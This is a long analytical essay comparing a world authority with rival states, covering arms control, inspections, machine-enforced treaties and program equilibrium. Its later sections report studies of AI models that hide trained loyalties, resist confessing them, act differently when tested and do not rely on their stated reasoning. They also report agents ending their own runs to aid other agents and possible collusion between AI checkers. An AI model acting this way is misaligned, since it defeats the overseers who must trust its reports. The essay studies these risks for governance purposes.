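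The record so far supports Hanson. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a great deal of money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people but came nowhere near threatening civilisation. Yet we can't be sure from past weapons what the next one will do, and a contagious disease, unlike a rifle or a bomb, spreads without further effort from the attacker.

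Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Both sides have extreme scenarios, and it is hard to weigh a world destroyed by a hobbyist against a world government that goes permanently wrong. The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that universal surveillance would not stop officials from enforcing laws selectively or outlawing things that ought to be legal. Surveillance might also radicalise some people and so enlarge the group it was meant to catch.

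### Did division help Europe?

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel makes the best-known historical case for having many powers rather than one. Rome at its height ruled most of Europe's people, and no later state has ruled a similar share for long. Scheidel argues that the failure to rebuild the empire made modern prosperity possible. In China, one empire usually followed another. Northern rulers needed strong armies against the horsemen of the steppe, and those armies could also unify the country. Western Europe faced no such threat and stayed divided.

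Scheidel told Rorotoko, a website that interviews authors, that 1,500 years of competition allowed sustained innovation, while large empires elsewhere prevented it. Historians often illustrate the idea with ocean voyages. Portugal turned Columbus down before Spain agreed to pay for his expedition in 1492. When the Chinese court stopped Admiral Zheng He's long voyages in the 1430s, China had no other court that could continue them.

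Reviewers disagree about how much this explains. Bryan Ward-Perkins (2021), in *Walter Scheidel, Escape from Rome*, describes "a long book with a big theory", which traces Europe's resistance to empire to its geography and culture. A reviewer in Reason, an American magazine, thought the fall of Rome almost certainly led to a lasting system of rival states. He had doubted that this system led to modern growth, but found Scheidel's case persuasive. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) praises the scholarship but finds the argument unconvincing.

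Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years before its living standards began their long rise around 1800, so division alone can't have caused the rise. India was also divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first, while China made great advances in printing and gunpowder under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the country. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives more weight to Britain's coal and to the land and resources of the Americas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks division helped Europe because its scholars formed one community across borders. A thinker whose government banned his books could print them abroad and still reach the same readers. If Mokyr is right, Europe benefited from the combination of political division and a shared culture.

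Scheidel himself says that competition caused much suffering, in Europe and far beyond it. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that made ocean travel possible were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Rivalry between European states corrected Portugal's mistake in rejecting Columbus, but it also helped to destroy the societies he reached.

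More direct evidence on fragility comes from *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), in which Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng compare the two regions. They argue that China's single government could tax its people more lightly and let the population grow faster in peacetime, because it did not have to pay for several rival armies. But China was more fragile when invaders broke through, since there was only one state to defeat. On this account, unification lowered costs in peacetime but made invasions more damaging, which is the pattern in the table of baskets.

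### One culture, many governments

Hanson argues that the world is already losing its variety, even without a common government. Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops* compares humanity to a car that stays on the road only while the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Culture likewise needs many different societies, strong selection among them, and change slow enough for selection to keep up. Three hundred years ago, Hanson writes, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. When one adopted harmful customs, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and neighbours took its place. A few hundred national cultures have since replaced the peasant ones, and a single global elite culture now dominates those. Customs now change quickly and almost no culture dies out, so nothing removes the harmful changes.

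Hanson is talking about norms that one person can't easily change alone, such as when to marry and how many children to have, not technology or business methods, which firms still test against one another. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. In a few centuries, small religious groups that double every twenty years, such as the Amish, could take over and repeat the cycle.

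Birth rates have fallen below replacement in countries governed as differently as Italy, Iran and China, which fits a shared cause. But that cause could be higher incomes and reliable contraception, and many people may want small families. Whether low birth rates count as a failure depends on what one values. Hanson replies that people need to have descendants if they want their descendants to achieve anything.

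If Hanson is right, nearly 200 independent governments have done little to protect the world from this kind of drift. Uniting them would therefore reduce variety less than it seems, but it could remove the last chance that some country would break away and do things differently. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a world government that is very good at pleasing its residents and preserving itself. Such a government could prevent any rival from appearing while its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction. Hanson fears this more than a clumsy government, which probably wouldn't last. He admits that his own remedy, splitting the world into many closed societies, would greatly reduce innovation, and he has since looked for ways to keep cultures adaptive without fragmentation or mass death.

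### How often would a failure spread?

Ten polities again each fail 10 per cent of the time, and survivors restore half of what is lost, but some failures now spread and destroy all ten. A single order also fails 10 per cent of the time, but nobody is left to repair it, so its average loss is always 10 per cent.

| Share of failures that destroy everyone | Average loss with ten polities |
|---|---|
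| None | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% |
| All | 65% |

The two arrangements are equal when about one failure in eighteen spreads. With 200 polities, a single order does better once about one failure in 370 spreads. If survivors repaired nothing, a single order would do better if failures spread at all. These figures assume that a single order is as likely to fail as each polity. A struggle for control could make it more likely to fail, while having no rival to fear would make it less likely.

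Bad economic plans, stagnation and most bad laws do their worst damage at home, and neighbours can learn from them or help to undo them. The risk of such failures is a reason to prefer many powers. Nuclear war, a deliberately released pandemic and extreme warming harm other countries before anyone can repair the damage, which is a reason to prefer one authority, or at least rules that no state can refuse. Tyranny belongs with the first group while free countries can resist it, but with the second if a single tyrant could conquer the rest. An accident that even careful governments would fail to foresee gives little reason to prefer either arrangement. Cultural drift is a reason to prefer many societies only if they are truly separate, and today's states are not.

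## How much can independent powers save by agreement?

Rival governments keep many bargains that nobody enforces. During the Cold War, each superpower left the other's spy satellites alone because attacking them would have put its own at risk. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, uses this example to explain how states that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a government above them. A government tempted to cheat has to weigh a quick gain against losing the other side's later cooperation.

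In the earlier example, a power that broke the agreement to limit arms gained about 1 that year and lost 5 in every later one. If a government values each year's income at a fraction w of the previous year's, the later losses are worth 5w + 5w² + 5w³ + …, or 5w/(1 − w). This is more than 1 whenever w is above one sixth, so even a very impatient government would keep the agreement.

More generally, suppose cheating brings a gain of G each year until the other side notices, and the collapse of the agreement then brings a loss of L a year. If the other side notices after one year, the agreement holds when w is at least G/(G + L). If it takes three years, w³ has to be at least that large.

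| Yearly gain from cheating | Yearly loss afterwards | Lowest w if the rival notices after one year | Lowest w if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A leader who thinks only of his own time in office, and has a one-in-four chance of losing it each year, has a w of 0.75. He would keep the agreement in the second row if his rival noticed cheating within a year, but not if it took three years. No agreement can push arms below the minimum that the war constraint sets, however patient both governments are.

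Retaliation also has to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act when an opponent breaks a treaty, and that it keeps observing the terms long after the opponent has stopped. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019. In the table, a five-year delay in responding has the same effect as a five-year delay in noticing.

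### Bargaining over the terms

Governments have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and Fearon argues that patience makes choosing harder. Suppose a treaty could save two powers 10 a year between them, but one version gives 6 to the first power and 4 to the second, and the other does the reverse. If the treaty would last two years, the second power does better to accept the worse version and collect 8 than to hold out for a year and then collect 6. If it would last twenty years, the second power collects 80 by accepting the worse version and 84 by holding out for six years to get the better one, but the two powers together lose 10 a year while it holds out.

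A long future makes a treaty easier to keep, but it also gives each side more reason to delay signing it. Fearon suggests that this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories based only on cheating.

Governments don't always negotiate to save money. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government that seeks an advantage may want to limit the weapons its rival is good at building and spend the savings on other weapons.

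### What would let rivals disarm further?

In Fearon's 2018 model, states can safely hold fewer arms when defence has the advantage and when they place little value on each other's territory. The table shows how large these effects can be by changing one assumption at a time in the earlier example, in which each power needed 10 units of arms to deter a rival that could secretly add 10 more.

| Change to the example | Arms each power needs |
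|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| An attacker needs two units to match one of the defender's | 2.4 |
| A conqueror gets half as much from its neighbour's territory | 1.5 |
| A conqueror gets nothing from its neighbour's territory | 0 |
| Trade is worth 10 a year to each power, and war would end it | 3.7 |
| Trade is worth the same, but a conqueror could keep both powers' gains | No amount keeps the peace |
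| Each power can add only 5 units before the other notices | 3.3 |

If a conqueror gets nothing from its neighbour's land, even certain victory leaves it with about 88 a year, less than the 100 it already has. Both powers could then disarm completely without fearing each other. This may be part of why rich countries have become less interested in conquest, since an economy based on software and finance is harder to plunder than one based on mines and wheat.

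Trade makes peace more valuable, but it can also make a neighbour more worth conquering, or more dangerous to depend on. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japanese leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that might have stopped them.

### Military burdens over 150 years

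Fearon considers his model alongside the military burdens of the major powers over about 150 years. Between 1870 and 1913 the European great powers generally spent 3 to 5 per cent of national output on their forces in peacetime. At the height of the Second World War, Britain and Germany each spent more than half. The United States was still spending about 9 per cent in the late 1950s, and most estimates for the Soviet Union are well above 10 per cent. In 2025 the United States spent about 3 per cent and China less than 2.

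Since the Cold War, peacetime military burdens have fallen to or below their late nineteenth-century levels, although weapons are far more destructive and no government stands above the major powers. This would be roughly the expected result if nuclear weapons had made defence easier, by making it too dangerous to attack a country that has them, and if land had lost much of its value. But the fall could also have other explanations. The Soviet Union's collapse left its rivals with less to arm against, and output has grown so much that a smaller share of it buys far more weapons.

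The years after 1989 are the best evidence that independent powers can save a great deal without uniting. World military spending fell from more than 3 per cent of output in the late 1980s to a little over 2 per cent by 2000. Treaties did more to record and stabilize this reduction than to cause it. Spending fell mainly because one side in the Cold War stopped competing. Russia and Ukraine, both formerly part of the Soviet Union, have since shown how quickly military spending can rise again.

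### Why is arms control so rare?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for why states don't agree to arm less, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look. They point out that models such as Fearon's assume a state can always add some arms before its rival notices, but that inspectors could reduce this amount. In the last row of the table above, halving that amount lets both powers cut their arms by two thirds.

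Their explanation is that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The inspected state needs to be confident that its rival won't use this knowledge, but the rival can't credibly promise not to.

In the paper's model, inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side prefers a surprise attack to peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies alone would catch a cheat 30 per cent of the time, and that cheating stops being worthwhile at 60 per cent. To the inspecting side, peace is worth 90 and a surprise attack without inspections is worth 70. If every 10 percentage points of extra detection make an attack worth 5 more, an attack is worth 85 when detection reaches 60 per cent, so a deal is possible. If they made an attack worth 8 more instead,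 it would be worth 94 by that point, and no level of inspection would prevent both cheating and attack.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their model also implies that partial limits are easier to agree on than bans, because a state gains much less by hiding five nuclear weapons if it is already allowed a hundred than if it is allowed none.

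Iraq is their starkest case. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal laboratories, so inspectors had to examine both. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites, American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had ended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them.

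Coe and Vaynman think full access for inspectors would have prevented the war. This is open to doubt, since the American government also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. The evidence that Iraq feared the inspectors is much stronger than the evidence about what Washington would have done if inspections had satisfied it.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships in the ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. It also limited the size of each ship and its guns, and stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman explain that it didn't need them because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were very likely to notice.

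The same governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly raise an army from trained civilians, so only intrusive inspections would have shown who was cheating. Britain refused such inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and ministers feared that if France saw this, it would stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

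The negotiation over Japan's share of the tonnage gives some support to Fearon's view that bargaining is a separate obstacle to agreement. Japan wanted a ratio of 7 to 10 with the United States. American codebreakers read the telegrams telling Japan's delegates they could accept 6 to 10 if necessary, and the American delegation held out for that. If the Americans hadn't read the telegrams, both sides might have held out for much longer.

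The treaty saved money on battleships, but part of the competition moved to other ships. The powers built large cruisers up to the permitted 10,000 tons, until the 1930 London treaty limited those too. The United States and Japan also completed some of their unfinished battleships and battlecruisers as aircraft carriers. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties restrained some kinds of arming for over a decade, while others continued.

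Japan gave formal notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, behind screens so effective that American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size and guns. Even when spies could count battleships, they couldn't always determine their size. But the treaty collapsed because Japanese leaders no longer accepted an inferior ratio and said so openly, not because of hidden cheating, so no inspection could have saved it.

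### Warheads

Nuclear missiles are much easier to hide than battleships. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could limit their largest missiles in 1972 because satellites could by then count silos. Intermediate-range missiles on trucks could evade satellites by moving at night, so a ban on them required inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty instead gave each side continuous access to one of the other's production sites, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing how permitted missiles worked.

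Soviet politics also mattered. Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that its generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book argues that upheavals such as changes of leadership or social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, is a good test of the theory because it needed inspectors and lasted a long time. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts covered first to hide their design. The two governments carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in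 2020.

The inspections never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and a year later, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures. Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russia's strategic bomber bases while asking to inspect them. He also wanted to punish the United States for arming Ukraine, but his complaint is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections that had been safe enough in peacetime no longer were, or at least Russia could plausibly say so.

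New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Moscow says it received no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, 2026). The United States wants China to join any new agreement, while Russia wants to count British and French weapons. Adding participants would give negotiators more versions of the treaty to argue over.

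The United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The announced terms do not limit what either country may build.

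Coe and Vaynman list several ways to make inspections safer. A trusted third party could do the inspecting and report only whether the state had complied, better sensors could make visits unnecessary, and open societies have fewer secrets to lose. But a third party can be hard to keep independent. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and the CIA used them anyway. The next section covers whether a machine could do the job better.

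### Neighbours who stopped preparing for war

Some neighbours have stopped arming against each other, even without detailed verification. The political scientist Karl Deutsch called such groups "security communities" in 1957, meaning that their members have come to expect to settle disputes without fighting.

Canada and the United States took about a century to stop arming against each other. In 1817, after a war in which each had invaded the other, Britain and the United States agreed to keep no more than a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes. Warships on a lake are easy to see, so the agreement needed no inspectors. The rivalry continued, though, and Britain went on fortifying Quebec, built a canal to move troops out of reach of American guns, and kept most of its garrisons in Canada until 1871. As late as 1930 the US Army finished a plan for invading Canada, although by then hardly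 anyone expected to use it.

Today neither the United States nor Canada keeps forces to defend the border against the other. But Canada has about a ninth of the American population, and no army it could afford would stop a determined American invasion. Canada may be unprepared partly because defense would be hopeless. In 2025 President Trump repeatedly spoke of making Canada the fifty-first American state. Canadians were furious, and their government raised military spending, mainly to meet its commitments to allies, but it did not fortify the border.

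Western Europe is a stronger case, because France and Germany are similar in size and fought each other in 1870, 1914 and 1940. In 1951 they and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none could secretly prepare for war. The European Union grew out of this arrangement. Its members still have separate armies and no common government able to compel them by force, but they spend very little on defending against one another. When Germany announced a large increase in its forces after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, most of its neighbours welcomed it.

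### Did this need a protector?

American troops have been in Germany since 1945, and because of the American security guarantee, France did not have to rely on its own army to contain a German revival. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that if the Cold War ended and the superpowers withdrew from Europe, its states would start competing for security again. American troop numbers in Europe fell from over 300,000 to well under 100,000, and no such competition followed within the European Union. But the guarantee remained, so this only partly tests the prediction.

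Protection alone does not create a security community. Greece and Turkey have both been in NATO since 1952, under the same American guarantee. They came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and several times since, and in 2022 Greece spent a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other member, largely because of Turkey.

A security community also does not always need a protector. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both sides moved troops to the border, then agreed to dismantle forts and create a neutral zone. They have not come near war since. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil, two old rivals with secret nuclear programmes, began opening their plants to each other, and in 1991 they founded a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. No foreign army stood between them, though both had recently become democracies and faced American pressure over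 their nuclear programmes.

American protection probably made peace in Western Europe quicker and cheaper to achieve. But the United States spent a much larger share of its output on arms than its allies did, so American taxpayers paid for part of Europe's savings.

### A rough range

A world authority would save about 2 per cent of world output on arms, by the earlier estimate. How much of this could independent powers save by agreement instead?

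The lowest estimate assumes that the great powers still distrust each other and limit only weapons they can count. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, about a tenth of American military spending at the 2025 rate. A treaty that halved that cost would save about a twentieth of the American military budget. Adding limits on large ships and missiles might bring the saving to 0.2 per cent of world output, a tenth of what a world authority could save.

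A return to the world military burden of 2000 would save another 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of output, but it would require relations between the great powers to improve as much as they did after 1989. The highest estimate is a saving of 1.2 per cent, if the whole world spent 1.3 per cent of output on arms, as the European Union did in 2022. That is three fifths of what a world authority could save. Latin America, where wars between states have been rare since 1945, spends a similar share of output on arms.

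A range from a tenth to three fifths therefore seems reasonable, and the lower half seems more realistic for the United States, China and Russia as they are now. Both ends are weakly supported. The low figure is based on a guess about which weapons rivals could agree to limit. The high figure depends on the assumptions that the world could copy a region that had American protection, shared institutions and a common enemy to the east, and that all military spending is wasted. Coe and Vaynman allow that perhaps only half of it is lost to the civilian economy, though this would reduce the savings from both unification and treaties.

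The arms races in their paper's three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of those races, not how much of them a treaty could have prevented.

The range also leaves out war. If agreements made a war between nuclear powers half as likely, that could be worth far more than any savings on arms, but nobody knows how likely such a war is to begin with.

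## Could machine-enforced treaties replace a world authority?

On the rough range above, ordinary treaties would miss at least two fifths of the possible saving on arms. A power that signs one still has to deter a sudden attack, because its rival's soldiers might obey an order to launch one. MacAskill suggests in his essay on path-dependence for Forethought that two powers could remove this danger by building the treaty into their armed forces. The plan adapts his machine-enforced constitution and uses the same tests for drift. The two governments train one AI on the treaty, and each builds all its military and police machines to obey the treaty and to refer unclear cases to that AI. Each government also has to check that all the other's systems obey the treaty, which a single world government wouldn't need to do.

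If every step works, neither government can break the treaty, because its own machines would not carry out the order. The two powers in the earlier example, which each needed 10 units of arms to deter a sudden attack, could then disarm. The plan could also solve the commitment problem behind preventive wars. If a rising state's army would never fight for more than half, its declining neighbour could trust its promise to keep sharing equally.

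Without such a treaty, automated armies could make promises harder to trust. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to break a treaty, leak the breach to the press or fear prosecution, while machines may do none of these. An AI agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government, which would then struggle to prove that it hadn't ordered the breach. The article therefore proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty.

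### How much of this exists?

Nobody can yet build machines that reliably keep to a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* describes one design in which an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. The agent looks for clauses that its plan might breach, weighs the plausible readings, consults the rulings of an arbitration body if the text is unclear, and refuses to act if the risk of a breach is too high. Language models already show considerable legal knowledge. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, earned average to superior scores from judges who didn't know their origin.

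But a model doesn't always use the reasoning it writes down. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which lawyers establish from states' conduct and their beliefs about what the law requires. The models described this method correctly and gave plausible answers, but further questions revealed that they had relied on a general search of the literature instead. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A foreign inspector therefore couldn't rely on an agent's account of its own motives.

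The inspector would need evidence beyond the words themselves. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no equivalent measurement would reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. MacAskill places his hopes in progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

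Tests of current methods are not encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's secret. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting with the model, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which gave the model many pieces of text to complete. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse than the best tool. The best tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned their habit from examples and had the toughest training against confession.

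The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better. But a government hiding a loyalty in its army would also try harder than these researchers did, and a treaty that a country's survival depended on would need inspectors who almost never missed a hidden loyalty.

Governments could also watch the computers that train and run the AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers develop them much further.

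Better machines might ease the problem of inspectors learning too much, which Coe and Vaynman identified in ordinary arms control. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that takes a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The operator can also see everything the device sends to the inspector, so neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration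 device in a few months, but they have published only a design.

The device can't help with a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes that governments can detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but acknowledges that this number comes from a single analysis and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on that access would bring back Coe and Vaynman's problem.

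MacAskill's treaty also has to cover much more than data centres. The methods of Baker and colleagues are for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but a drone or a missile might need only one chip, and human soldiers need none. Two powers could hardly rely on such a treaty while either kept a large human army, unless the machines on both sides were strong enough to stop it.

Imperfect verification can still save money. If inspectors could guarantee that neither of the two powers was hiding more than 1 unit of arms, each would need only about 0.6 units instead of 10. This would not hold if the hidden unit were something like a secret superintelligence, which could defeat a much larger force by itself.

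### Programs that read each other

The theory behind such treaties is older than the technology. In the earlier examples, cooperation between rivals mostly depended on their meeting again, so that one could punish the other for cheating. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that players who can read each other's instructions can cooperate even if they meet only once.

His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate), whatever the other does. With the payoffs below, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2.

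| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2 each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 3 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, ordinary players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Suppose instead that each player must submit a computer program to play for it, and the programs can read each other. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both players get 2. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's program would defect and the first player would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. In a treaty, the programs would be the AI systems that command the two armies.

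Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two governments are very unlikely to write identical software. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a less fragile program, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

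Two such programs cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement with this property can be proved. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it. They also never cooperate with a program that defects.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program cooperates at random a small fraction of the time, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. After about 20 steps on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates at random and all the rest copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each simulation has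 to start almost two more on average, so their number can grow exponentially. This would matter for a treaty between the United States, China and Russia.

All these programs are short, and their behaviour follows from their code. A modern AI system consists of billions of numbers, and an inspector can learn very little about what it will do by reading them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible, so imperfect inspection may still be useful.

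Duclaux and colleagues present this result as a warning that AI systems meant to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them. They cite reports on this year's incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for other agents. Two treaty-enforcing systems might do something similar if they understood each other better than their governments understood either of them.

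Even loyal programs can enforce an unfair bargain. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the table, that minimum is 1. Suppose that one program always cooperates, that the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, and that each defects if the other player submits a different program. The first player then gets 1.2 on average and the second 2.4. Either would get at most 1 by switching programs, so the bargain holds, although both could have had 2. Programs that read each other's code can therefore enforce a bargain, but the players still face Fearon's problem of bargaining over its terms.

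### Merging two rivals into one

Two powers could also replace their separate AI systems with one successor that pursued a compromise between their goals. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything.

Suppose North and South control resources worth 100 between them. North would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. Fighting is therefore worth 48 to North and 32 to South. A merger would save the 20, and if they split it equally, 58 would go towards North's goals and 42 towards South's.

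North and South would have to write the successor's instructions carefully. Suppose each side values every extra unit as much as the last, and they tell the successor to maximise 58 per cent of North's goal plus 42 per cent of South's. It would spend everything on North, because each unit counts for more there. They could instead fix the shares in advance, or tell the successor to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. That product, (N − 48)(S − 32), is largest when N is 58 and S is 42, a split economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

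A merger could do better than dividing the resources if some uses served both goals. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants future lives to be blissful and another that wants them to be wise. Together, the groups create a society whose members are both. If every unit spent this way served each goal 80 per cent as well as a unit spent on that goal alone, North and South would each get 80.

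Setting the shares by strength gives each side a reason to arm before the merger. If North could raise its chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent, its share would rise permanently from 58 to 66. The two sides might therefore arm fastest just before they merged. Agreeing early to base the shares on their current strength would reduce this danger. They would also have to hand their weapons over to the successor in small, matching steps, because whichever side kept its weapons longest could demand new terms.

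### Promises and threats

Machines that reliably keep promises would also reliably carry out threats. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would gain her nothing, so he may doubt that she would do it. But if a program he can read will press it automatically, he has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000.

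Bob can protect himself with a program that never pays. If Alice reads it first, she has no reason to threaten him. If both commit before reading the other's program and Alice's program makes the threat, the button destroys his money and she loses her $500. Alice might take that risk if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three, since she would gain $1,000 if he paid and lose $500 if he didn't.

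Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make possible "iron-clad contracts" between people who don't trust each other, but they worry about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. On many moral views, even a few such threats could ruin the future if people carried them out. For example, if suffering counted 100 times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness, using 1 per cent of all resources to cause suffering would outweigh the good done with the other 99. Decent people might be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

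Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats. Little has been published on the topic, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats will encourage them. A world authority might punish extortion as governments do at home, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

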